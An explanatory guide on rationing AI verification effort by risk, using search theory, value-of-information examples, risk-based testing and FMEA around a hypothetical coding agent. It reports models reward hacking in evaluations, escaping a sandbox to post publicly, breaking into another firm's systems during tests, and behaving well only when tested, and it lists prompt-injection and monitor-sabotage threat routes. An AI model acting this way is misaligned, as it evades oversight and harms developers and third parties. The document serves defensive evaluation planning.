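# How to Divide Limited Verification Effort Across an AI System by Risk

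## What is being rationed, and why can't everything be checked equally?

Risk-based verification of AI systems means examining some parts and uses of a system more closely than others, according to how much harm each could do. Developers and auditors ration verification effort, which is the expert time, computing power and access they use to find out whether a system is as safe as its developer claims. Verification includes a company's own testing, evaluation by outside specialists, and audits.

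Evaluators can direct verification effort at components, capabilities or deployment paths. A component is a part of the system that they can examine separately, such as a filter that blocks requests for malicious code. A capability is something a model can do, whether or not it normally does it, such as breaking into a computer network. A deployment path is a way that a model comes to act on the world, such as use by the developer's staff before any customer has the model.

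Outside scrutiny of deployment paths is fairly new. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. In early 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR instead assessed AI agents (models that act through tools, over many steps) used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). By November 2026, at least one of those developers, OpenAI, had a policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*, with separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

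### Testing a model and testing a system

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output, and a system is the whole product around it. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists what a system may add: document retrieval to ground the answers, filters on inputs and outputs, tools, autonomous planning, and other agents. Each addition changes what can go wrong. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot with the same tendency may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments may process the wrong refund.

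A model can test well and still be part of an unsafe system. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in a standard test, where testers make the requests directly. In the product, a retrieval component may feed it a web page in which a stranger has hidden instructions. A tool may have far wider permissions than the task needs, and perhaps nobody reads the monitor's alerts. These faults lie outside the model, so testing the model alone will not reveal them. Apollo Research makes the same point about organisations, arguing that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments.

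Two releases from September 2026 show how testing a model differs from testing the product built on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, its published account of tests on the new release, explains that the two are one model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser ones. Testing the model without its safeguards therefore gives one result for two products with different risks. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a test of that model as an agent without the additional safeguards the company applies in production. The model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. This result is useful for judging the model, but it probably overstates the product's risk,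 by an amount that depends on the safeguards the test left out.

Outsiders cannot always do the missing checks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, could not properly test the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The article concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model is safe to release. At the least, the outside check did not fully cover the version customers would get.

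Other tests are still needed when the whole system is tested. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to reproduce the product's memory, tools and filters in the test environment, which takes work, and notes that results from different deployments are hard to compare. When a system fails, component tests help locate the fault. For example, the fix for a private data leak depends on whether the data leaked during a tool call or in the final output.

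### Risk, hazards and threat models

Risk combines the chance of a harm with its severity, and in its simplest form it is probability times loss. Suppose a refund chatbot has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a fraud that costs $2 million. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. If that figure ignores safeguards, it is the inherent risk. If a check then stops nine in ten such frauds, the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards, is $2,000 a year. That reduction depends entirely on the check being as effective as assumed, so a low residual risk can itself be a reason to examine a safeguard closely. Developers use the term in much the same way. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal advisory group that reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then assesses the residual risk.

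A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when combined with certain conditions in its surroundings. A chatbot with permission to pay refunds of any size is in a hazardous state even if no fraudster has found it yet. A threat model describes a route from a capability or behaviour to a specific harm, including who or what causes it. In this example, the cause is a fraudster who discovers which phrases make the chatbot pay.

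A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, counts harm as severe if it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The refund chatbot's risks fall far below that bar, so such a framework can only partly determine what to check.

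### Why effort is scarce

Suppose a company offers 5 models, each of which can run with 4 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model), 6 sets of tools and 3 languages, and that it worries about 10 areas of risk. That makes 5 × 4 × 6 × 3 × 10 = 3,600 combinations. Examining them all thoroughly, at two expert-days each, would take 7,200 working days, or about 33 years for one person. A sixth model would add 720 combinations. If the company has 360 expert-days and divides them equally, each combination gets about 48 minutes, which is too little to find difficult problems.

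Many of the 3,600 will be near-duplicates, but testing a few and generalising from them is risky with AI. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It also warns that it is harder to generalise from particular tests because the models are complex and opaque, configurations change fast, outputs are unpredictable, and small changes in input can alter the output. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) suspected that the prompts in its test set-up and the exact wording of tasks could influence how often a model cheats.

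That evaluation also shows why running more tests does not remove the need for experts to read what the model did and decide what it means. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that it completes half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) when it left them out. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement.

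The burden of checking grows as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR grades a task by the time human testers need for it, so longer tasks take more expert time. A 24-hour task, for example, would occupy one tester for three eight-hour days. In biology, SecureBio, which tests models for biosecurity risks, compares them with human specialists who often answer only a subset of the questions. AI may relieve some of this shortage of expert time, though perhaps not yet in designing tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is one narrow trial, and models may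 well be more help in running tests than in designing them.

**Computing power.** Checks on a running system use computing power that the system could otherwise use for its main work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI introduced new monitoring after a security incident in 2026, with a computing overhead of about 20%. Monitoring keeps using computing power after release, unlike pre-release testing, but both draw on the same machines. Outside evaluators usually have far fewer machines.

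**Access.** An evaluator with staff and computers still needs access to the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared. Access can also be partial. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual guardrails, but METR concluded that it could not use these to check whether models were learning to evade the company's monitoring, which would take deep access to internal systems.

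Even when an evaluator gets internal access, readers may not be able to see the evidence behind its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but a second auditor would have little evidence to check them against.

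One limited resource is time. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's AI-assisted compilation of disclosures by developers and evaluators. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of the same model because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Some evaluators have had longer, such as METR, which received GPT-5 four weeks before launch. The compilation leaves out models whose testing times nobody published. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. Anthropic's two system cards of September 2026 are 15 weekdays apart, so an evaluator who spent 20 business days on the first model would still have been testing it when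 the second came out.

### A coding agent

Consider a company that builds a coding agent, an AI system that can write to software repositories (the shared stores in which programmers keep a project's code). The company sells the agent to customers. Its own engineers use it too, including on the code with which they train and monitor the next model. The agent has these parts:

- the model, which reads the task and chooses each action;
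- the system prompt;
- a retrieval component, which brings in files, bug reports and documentation;
- tools, among them a command line and the connection that writes to repositories;
- credentials, which determine which repositories the agent can change;
- a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which it runs commands;
- filters on requests and outputs;
- a monitor, which watches a session and can stop it;
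- human review of code changes before they take effect.

Its routes to harm run across these parts, and they differ between deployment paths.

| Route to harm | Deployment path | Parts most involved |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for malicious software and gets it | Sale to customers | Model, filters |
| A stranger hides instructions in a bug report; the agent follows them and leaks passwords | Customer and internal use | Retrieval, model, credentials |
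| The agent deletes data or introduces a security flaw by mistake | Customer and internal use | Model, tools, human review |
| The agent gets round a restriction in order to finish its task | Any long unattended run | Sandbox, credentials, monitor |
| The agent weakens the company's own monitoring or training code | Internal use | Credentials, monitor, human review |
| The agent reaches outside systems during a test with safeguards reduced | Test run | Sandbox, monitor |

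Some of these have already happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in internal use that got round its sandbox and posted work to a public repository, although it had been instructed to post only to an internal channel. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured this kind of behaviour. The incident that prompted OpenAI's new monitoring is a precedent for the test-run route. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models undergoing cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face.

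Whether internal or external use is riskier depends on the threat model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a model acting against its developer's intentions is less likely to cause catastrophic harm in external use than in internal use. For requests for malicious software, external use is presumably riskier, since the customers are numerous and mostly strangers.

The company that built the coding agent therefore has three separate decisions to make: what to check, in what order, and how deeply. A mistake in the list of things to check is the hardest to repair. If the company lists only the nine parts, it may test every one and never check what happens when the agent edits the monitor's code, however carefully it orders the list. To set the order, software engineers traditionally use risk-based testing, which ranks items by the likelihood and impact of failure, while the frontier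 safety frameworks start from a short list of dangerous capabilities.

A risk that ranks high does not necessarily need a deep check. Requests for malicious software suit a screening test, a low-effort and usually automated test that shows whether a more demanding one is needed, because a computer can send the agent thousands of such requests overnight. The route through the company's own monitoring code needs a deep assessment, in which experts trace which credentials the agent holds, read the records of past sessions, and try to get a harmful change past the human reviewers.

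## How much checking does a given risk deserve?

The company that built the coding agent has a list of routes to harm and a limited number of expert-weeks to check them. A larger risk deserves more of those weeks, but usually fewer than in proportion to its size, because experts tend to find less in each additional week they spend on the same item. The US Navy developed the mathematics of this trade-off in the 1940s to decide how to divide a search for a submarine or a downed pilot between regions of sea.

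Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, traces the method to a confidential 1946 report by the mathematician Bernard Koopman. Koopman (1957) published a reworked version of the report's chapter on the subject. The first edition of the US national search and rescue manual also incorporated the theory, according to *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*. In verification, the regions correspond to the items on the company's list, the distance a ship can sail corresponds to expert time, and the hidden target corresponds to a flaw.

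### The rule, step by step

Suppose first that a single item contains a flaw, and testers spend x weeks on it in n short looks. Each look has the same small chance, kx/n, of finding the flaw, whatever happened in the earlier looks. The chance that testers miss the flaw in every look is (1 − kx/n)^n, which approaches e^(−kx) as the looks become shorter and more numerous. The chance of finding the flaw is therefore 1 − e^(−kx).

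The number k measures how easy the flaw is to find. At k = 0.3 per week, the chance of finding it is 26% after one week of work, 59% after three weeks and 88% after seven, and it never reaches 100%. Koopman assumed that the searcher moves at random. Engler calls this conservative but realistic, since navigational errors make even a systematic search partly random.

Next come the stakes. If the item has a flaw with probability p, the flaw would cost L, and the company fixes whatever it finds, then x weeks of checking prevent an expected loss of

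pL(1 − e^(−kx)).

The weekly gain from a little more time is the slope of this curve, kpLe^(−kx). It shrinks as x grows, which economists call diminishing returns.

Now let several items compete for the same weeks. If another hour on item A would prevent more loss than the last hour spent on item B, the company should move an hour from B to A. It can keep improving the plan in this way until the last hour brings the same gain, λ, on every item that gets any time. Setting kpLe^(−kx) equal to λ and solving for x gives

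x = (1/k) × ln(kpL/λ).

An item gets no time if even its first hour would gain less than λ, which happens when kpL is below λ. The budget determines λ, which falls as the number of weeks increases.

Because of the logarithm, effort grows slowly with risk. With k = 0.3 and λ fixed, doubling an item's risk adds 2.3 weeks of effort, whether the risk goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100.

Suppose the company has 12 expert-weeks and has estimated the expected annual loss from four of its routes to harm, using invented figures. Hidden instructions that make the agent leak passwords have an expected loss of $20 million, from a 10% chance of a $200 million loss. The expected loss is $8 million from the agent weakening the company's own monitoring code, $3 million from accidental deletion of data, and $0.5 million from the agent reaching outside systems during a test run. Let k be 0.3 for all four.

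When applied to all four routes at once, the formula allots −3.9 weeks to the test-run route, so the company removes that route and solves again for the other three. Huang and Lyu (2005) use the same procedure in *Optimal Testing Resource Allocation, and Sensitivity Analysis in Software Development* to divide testing time between software modules, and they add a weight for each module's importance. The company's four routes get about 7.1, 4.1, 0.8 and 0 weeks, which prevents 23.9 of the total expected loss of 31.5. The three routes that get time each end with a remaining risk of about 2.4, and the fourth was already below that level.

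| Plan | Weeks on each route | Loss prevented if the ratings are right | Loss prevented if the fourth risk is really 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan for these ratings | 7.1, 4.1, 0.8, 0 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| In proportion to risk | 7.6, 3.0, 1.1, 0.2 | 23.7 | 24.7 |
| Equal split | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 18.7 | 30.3 |
| Everything on the top route | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 19.5 | 19.5 |

If the ratings are right, splitting effort in proportion to risk does almost as well as the best plan, while the two cruder plans lose about a fifth. A company that knows roughly how large its risks are therefore loses little by using the proportional split instead of calculating the best plan.

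Pietrantuono (2020) makes a similar comparison for software testing in *On the testing resource allocation problem*. The example, based on a real homeland security system, divides 100 units of effort among five components that contain an estimated 592 faults. The best split finds 366 faults, 4% more than the 351 found by a split based on code size. Most of the change comes from one component with 194 expected faults, which gets 38 units instead of 28. Both totals are predictions from the same exponential curve, so the 4% gain assumes that the curve is right.

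The rule also determines the order of work. The company should spend about three weeks on the password leak alone, until the remaining risk there has fallen to 8. It should then divide its time between that route and the monitoring code, adding accidental deletion after about nine and a half weeks and the test-run route after 27 weeks. If the budget grows partway through, the company can continue with the same plan, because Koopman showed that extending an optimal plan gives the same totals as planning for the larger budget from the start.

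### When a rating is wrong

Suppose the test-run route carries a true risk of 20. A company could easily underrate this risk because no customers are present, but OpenAI's models broke into another firm's systems during tests of this kind. The "best" plan spends nothing on the route, so it still prevents 23.9. The equal split now prevents 30.3, and a company that knew the true risk could have prevented 34.7.

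The best plan beats the equal split by 5.2 when every rating is right, but loses to it by 6.3 when one rating is badly wrong. An equal split is still a poor choice for a company whose ratings are roughly right. The routes that the plan assigns no checks deserve the most suspicion, because an unchecked route produces no evidence that its rating was too low.

A company can allow for this doubt in the formula. If it sees a 10% chance that the test-run risk is really 20, the expected risk is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.45, just enough for the route to get a little time. Reserving a full week for it loses 0.6 if the low rating was right and gains 4.4 if the true figure is 20, so the week is worthwhile if the chance of such an error is above about one in eight. It may be worthwhile at a lower chance, since a week of testing also shows whether the rating was sensible. Choosing some checks at random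 also protects against a wrong rating. For software modules, *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) accounts for uncertainty in the reliability estimates when choosing what to test, and notes that testers have to estimate the model's parameters while they are testing.

Ratings also go wrong simply because reviewers disagree. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings scored by human reviewers. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's whole improvement of 0.53 over about five months. Reviewers also differ in which failures they mark down most, so a firm that assigns its engineers to the worst-scoring failure may fix the wrong one.

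### When a check can change a decision

Besides guiding repairs, a check can inform decisions such as whether to release a product. Its value to such a decision is how much the expected outcome improves when the company decides after seeing the result instead of before. Decision theorists call this the value of information. If no possible result would change what the company does, the check has no value to that decision.

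Suppose releasing the coding agent gains 10, a flaw would cost 200, and the company cannot repair the flaw in time. If the chance of a flaw is p, releasing without a check is worth 10 − 200p on average, and holding the product back is worth 0. Without a check, the company should release if p is below 5%. A perfect check would let it release only when there is no flaw, which is worth 10(1 − p) on average. The company should pay at most the difference between 10(1 − p) and the value of the better unchecked choice.

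| Chance of a flaw | Better choice without a check | Worth without a check | Worth with a perfect check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 8 | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| 5% | Either | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 10% | Hold back | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 90% | Hold back | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The check is most useful at a 5% risk, where the company is undecided about releasing the product. At 90%, the company would hold the product back anyway, and the check has only a 10% chance of changing that decision. Ranking cases by risk would put the 90% case first. That order would be right if the company had time for repairs, because the check might show engineers what to fix.

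Real checks miss some flaws, and a weak check may be worth nothing. In the 10% case, if a test finds half of all flaws and never raises a false alarm, a pass lowers the chance of a flaw to 5.3%. That is still above 5%, so the company holds the product back whatever the result. If the test finds 60% of flaws, a pass lowers the chance to 4.3% and the company releases the product, which makes the test worth 1.4. At k = 0.3, a test needs about two and a half weeks before a pass could change the decision, so a company with only one week to spare should spend it elsewhere. In the search model, by contrast, the first week on an item is always the most useful.

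Zhang and Esposito prove the corresponding result for repairs. If repairs cannot respond to an evaluation's findings, the evaluation has no gross value, and its net value is minus its cost. In the firm they studied, findings arrived every two weeks, but the production version of the agent changed only three times in five months. This suggests that the firm was shorter of repair capacity than of information, although, as they note, bundling many changes into few releases would produce the same pattern. If the shortage was real, the firm might have gained more from another engineer than from another reviewer.

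A developer can easily find out whether a planned check is useless in this way by writing down beforehand what they would do after each possible result. *From More to Better* (2026), which is about evaluating AI products, recommends giving every evaluation a clear role in decisions. A test of one debugging task may only help engineers improve a coding agent, whereas rare but damaging failures may be enough to block a launch. A written plan isn't binding, though, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that other priorities may override accurate results from tests of dangerous capabilities.

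### Risks that are hard to test

The allocation rule ranks items by kpL, so a large risk can get no testing time because testing it achieves little. If the example had a fifth route with a risk of 20 and k = 0.02, perhaps a fault that appears only in very unusual sessions, the first week of testing it would prevent a loss of 0.4. Testing the other routes still prevents about 0.7 a week at the end of the plan, so the fifth would get no time. Spending all 12 weeks on it would prevent only 4.3 and leave 15.7.

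The zero here means that testing is a poor way to reduce the risk, not that the risk is acceptable. If narrower credentials would halve the damage the agent could do, they would prevent 10 without anyone finding the fault. The company could also delay until it has a better test. A test that raised k to 0.3 would prevent 14 in four weeks, compared with 1.5 for the existing test.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), developers who find a risk unacceptable should add safeguards and assess it again. If the risk remains unacceptable, they should halt deployment or recall the model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, later gains in capability, and safeguards that users bypass. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers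 often leave this margin out.

A risk budget builds such a limit into the plan by setting a ceiling on the risk that the company will tolerate from each item. With a ceiling of 2 on each of the original four routes, the coding-agent company would need about 13.6 weeks of testing. It has 12, so it must find more time, add a safeguard or postpone the release. The company could not have identified this shortfall from the allocation rule alone, because the rule divides the available time without setting a standard for how much is enough.

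In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose risk budgets for AI systems in operation. They divide a system's risk among datasets, hardware and models, and give each a maximum. A monitoring system then estimates how much of each budget the AI system is using and restricts the AI system when a budget runs out. These estimates are difficult to make because, as Banerjee and Raju acknowledge, the component risks are generally not observable and the components may interact. The guarantees hold only if the estimates are well calibrated.

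### Checks that share a weakness

Repeating a check brings diminishing returns even when the repeats are independent, and the returns fall much faster when the repeats share a blind spot. Suppose the company has three checks, each of which finds 60% of flaws. If their misses are independent, all three miss a flaw only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time, so together they find about 94%. Now suppose that 30% of flaws are of a kind that none of the three can detect, while each check still finds 60% of all flaws. Together they find at most 70%, and adding more checks of the same type cannot raise that limit. If the company multiplied the miss rates anyway, it would expect to miss about 6% of flaws when it was actually missing about 30%.

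A model's ability to recognise a test could be a blind spot of this sort. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a simple game in which an evaluator tests one copy of an AI, sees whether it complies, and then decides whether to deploy a second copy. In a well-designed test, the AI cannot tell testing from deployment. If it can, a misaligned model may comply in every test and misbehave once deployed, so a thousand tests with the same giveaway would add very little to the first.

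The items on an ordinary checklist can also fail together. In the interviewing study, one reviewer scored almost all the recordings of a pre-release version of the agent. Over several weeks in 2026, the average overall impression of that version fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while its scores on a nine-part technical checklist barely changed. A single general question caught a problem that all nine parts missed. A second check is therefore more useful if it would fail for different reasons from the first. For the coding agent, reading the logs of real sessions will probably add more than running another thousand prompts in the same test environment.

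### How well do the assumptions fit AI?

The exponential curve is the easiest assumption to relax. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered the curve fairly realistic for many military searches but not all, and worked out a method for other curves. Engler mentions oil prospecting as a case where the exponential fails. In AI testing it may fail at the start, since evaluators can spend weeks building a test environment before they can run their first useful test. Such an item may deserve either a serious effort or none, because a small amount of time would all go to preparation.

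The rule also adds up the items' risks as though they were separate. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) examines when engineers should test parts and when they should test the whole. For a two-part system with a known structure, testing the parts is better if one test of the whole costs at least as much as testing both parts. If all the tests cost the same, testing the whole is better. Engineers who may be wrong about how the parts fit together also need to reduce that uncertainty, and AI developers are usually in this position.

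Dividing testing time by risk also assumes that the company fixes what it finds. Huang and Lyu assume that engineers remove each fault at once and introduce no new ones. Pietrantuono, Potena and colleagues call immediate repair "very unrealistic" in *Multiobjective Testing Resource Allocation under Uncertainty*. Repairs also may not work as hoped. After the interviewing agent was updated in April 2026, its overall score rose, but its rate of critical failures also rose by 4.7 percentage points. A fault in the recording system may explain part of that increase. As a rough correction, the company can multiply each risk by the share of found flaws that it will fix. If engineers fix only half of the flaws found on a route rated 20, the route counts as 10 when the company divides its testing time.

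### Where the estimates come from

Software engineers can estimate p and k from the failure records of earlier versions, but AI developers often have no such record for the harms that worry them most. Ziosi and colleagues give loss of control over an AI system as an example of a risk without relevant historical data. They also caution that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, particularly when an organisation uses them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources, as the allocation rule does.

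Auditors must define what counts as a flaw before they can estimate its probability. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating an audit as a statistical estimate of the risk that a deployed system violates a stated requirement. Regulators have written some measurable requirements for fairness, but fewer for safety. Even with fairness, two groups reached opposite conclusions about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, because they defined fairness differently.

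The most detailed attempt at such numbers for AI is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which presents nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable groups. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success, and the damage per success. The method, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out in general form, starts with the risk when attackers use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve particular benchmark tasks. Finally, a computer draws many random values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

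Collecting estimates from human experts takes weeks or months. Experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and the nine who took part each had to supply 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. For the other models, a language model played the part of five different experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

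For the ransomware model, which has both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies its inputs together, which widened these gaps until the two estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Nobody knows which was closer to the truth, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

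An error of that size can make an allocation much less effective. If the third route in the coding-agent example, accidental deletion, had a true risk of 30 instead of 3, the original plan would prevent 29.7, while a plan based on the correct figure would prevent 42.8. Murray and colleagues think the estimates can also show evaluators where a new test would reduce uncertainty most, which applies the value of information to the estimates themselves. Their results give only limited guidance on where to test, because all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

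A company can still use rough estimates if it works with ranges. Huang and Lyu vary the detection rates and the expected numbers of faults in their model to see which change the best plan most. The coding-agent company could do the same with a low and a high figure for each route. If the password leak ranks first whichever figures are used, a more precise figure for it would change little. If a route gets no time at its low figure and five weeks at its high one, the company should improve that estimate first, perhaps with a few days of exploratory testing before it commits the rest of the 12 weeks.

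## How do engineers rank components for testing, and when do the rankings mislead?

Most software teams cannot put a dollar figure on each risk, so they rate risks low, medium or high and test the highest first, a practice known as risk-based testing. *A taxonomy of risk-based testing* (Felderer and Schieferdecker, 2019) defines it as testing in which the product's risks guide every phase, from the first plan to the decision to stop. The ratings are quick to make, but some common ways of combining them rank a deadly failure below a moderate one.

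### Risk-based testing, step by step

The testers begin by listing what can fail. Each item may be a component, a requirement or a type of fault. Stuart Reid, who convenes the working group on the international software testing standards, advises them to ask many people, because each knows of different risks. At the company with the coding agent, for example, the security staff may know which passwords the agent can reach, while the support staff may know what customers ask it to do.

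Next, the team rates each item's likelihood of failure and the impact a failure would have. Developers usually judge the likelihood, and the business side judges the impact. Felderer and Schieferdecker list complexity, new technology, frequent changes, many earlier defects and inexperienced developers as signs that a failure is likely. Reid adds frequency of use, since a fault in a feature people use every minute does more damage than the same fault in one they use once a day. He also warns that users tend to rate everything in their own area as high impact, which leaves testers unable to rank those items by impact.

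Engineers then use the ratings to decide the order and depth of the tests. They test the highest risks first so that these are covered if the schedule is cut short, and so that developers have the most time to fix the problems found there. Testing in greater depth may mean running more tests, setting stricter conditions for stopping, or using a specialist. The scores don't show how much more effort one item deserves than another, because the ratio between them depends on the scale. On scales of 1 to 3, a high-high risk scores 9 and a low-low risk scores 1, while on scales of 1 to 5 they score 25 and 1. Reid therefore uses scores only to decide which of two risks needs more testing.

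Finally, the team revises the ratings as results come in. A passed test lowers a component's likelihood rating, while a failed one also raises the ratings of neighbouring parts, because defects tend to cluster. If testers find that the coding agent can read a password file through one of its tools, they should look next at the other tools that use the same credentials. Reid reports that many projects rank their risks only once, at the start.

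Reid dates the practice to the early 1990s. *Risk Based Testing and Metrics* (Amland, 1999) gives a detailed early account of its use in a banking software project that ran from June 1994 to October 1995. The system had about 300 online transactions, 300 batch programs and 730,000 lines of code. Writing all the test scripts in advance would have taken two teams of 8 to 10 people, but the supplier could spare only one senior analyst per team. It persuaded the customer to accept a minimum level of testing for every function, followed by extra testing of the highest-risk functions by specialists who had not taken part in the first round.

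To estimate where faults were likely, the supplier rated each function from 1 to 3 on weighted indicators such as size, complexity and how much it had changed. It combined the result with the cost of a failure. When testers found many faults in a function, they could add tests or send it back to the developers.

Other practitioners were less cautious about low risks. The consultancy IQUIP summed up the idea as "No risk, no test" in *A Risk-Based Test Strategy* (1999), and O'Reilly's *Aligning Testing with Quality Risks* recommends spending little or no effort on marginal risks. Amland's minimum level of testing is safer for a company that doubts its ratings.

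### Extending the method to AI

The main international standards for software testing, the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, require all testing to be risk-based. In November 2025, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a technical specification numbered TS 42119-2, extended the series to AI. Testers who follow it use an AI system's risks to choose suitable tests. It describes tests of data quality and of models, explains ways to measure test coverage, and gives an example of a risk assessment. Other parts of the series deal with red-teaming and with systems that answer written prompts.

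Reid argues that the procedure is the same for AI and only the risks differ. His list for machine learning includes wrongly labelled training data, a model that has learned the wrong function, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. Each risk suggests a type of test, such as a check of the labels. He thinks someone might be able to estimate an average likelihood for some of these risks, but the impact always depends on the project. A company therefore cannot take its ranking from a standard.

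*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) applies the method to language models built into products such as clinical research software. The framework sorts risks into six categories and assigns tests to three layers: the guardrails, the orchestration code that connects the model to other parts, and the whole system. For the coding agent, a guardrail test might be a request for malicious software, and an orchestration test might check that text from a bug report never reaches the model as an instruction from the user. Zhou's evidence is a case study of one assistant.

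### Does it find more defects?

The evidence that risk-based testing finds more defects for the same effort is encouraging but limited. *Using Early Quality Assurance Metrics to Focus Testing Activities* (2013) reports a case in which engineers inspected four sections of a program and then prioritized two of them for testing. This took about 10% less testing effort and was equally effective. Other rules for choosing sections saved up to 34% of the effort, which means testers found about 50% more defects per unit of effort.

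These savings are hypothetical, because the engineers tested all four sections and then calculated what they would have saved by skipping some. They also compared many rules on the same small set of results, so the best rule probably did well partly by chance.

Felderer and Schieferdecker summarise three further studies. Carrozza, Pietrantuono and Russo moved testing effort between the components of a homeland security system as results came in, and found more defects than they would have by splitting it equally or by code size. The gain may be modest, as it was in Pietrantuono's later example from the same field. Felderer and Ramler studied risk-based testing at three companies through documents and interviews. They identified benefits such as finding additional defects and finding the most critical ones early, but had no comparison group. A literature review by Erdogan and colleagues found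 24 ways of combining risk analysis with testing, only one of which came with a complete tool.

The quantitative comparisons count defects, and the number of defects is a poor guide to harm. A ranking that sends testers to the parts with the most bugs will do well on this measure even if it misses the one flaw that could cause a disaster. None of these studies involved a language model, so they give little idea of how much the coding-agent company would gain.

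### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a more structured way to rank failures. It began in the US military in 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022). Engineers list how each part of a product could fail, what would cause the failure and what effect it would have. For the coding agent's command-line tool, the failure might be deleting the wrong folder, the cause a vague instruction, and the effect a customer's lost work.

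The team then gives each failure three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, with 10 for a danger to life. Occurrence measures how often the cause arises. Detection measures how likely existing checks are to miss the problem, from 1 if they will almost certainly catch it to 10 if they almost certainly will not. Multiplying the three gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. If the team rates the deleted folder 6 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 3 for detection, its score is 90. An FMEA can have hundreds of lines, and teams traditionally work down from the highest score until they run out of time.

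A failure that could kill someone but is rare and easy to catch scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while one that is moderate in every respect scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A team working down the list would deal with the moderate failure first and might never reach the deadly one.

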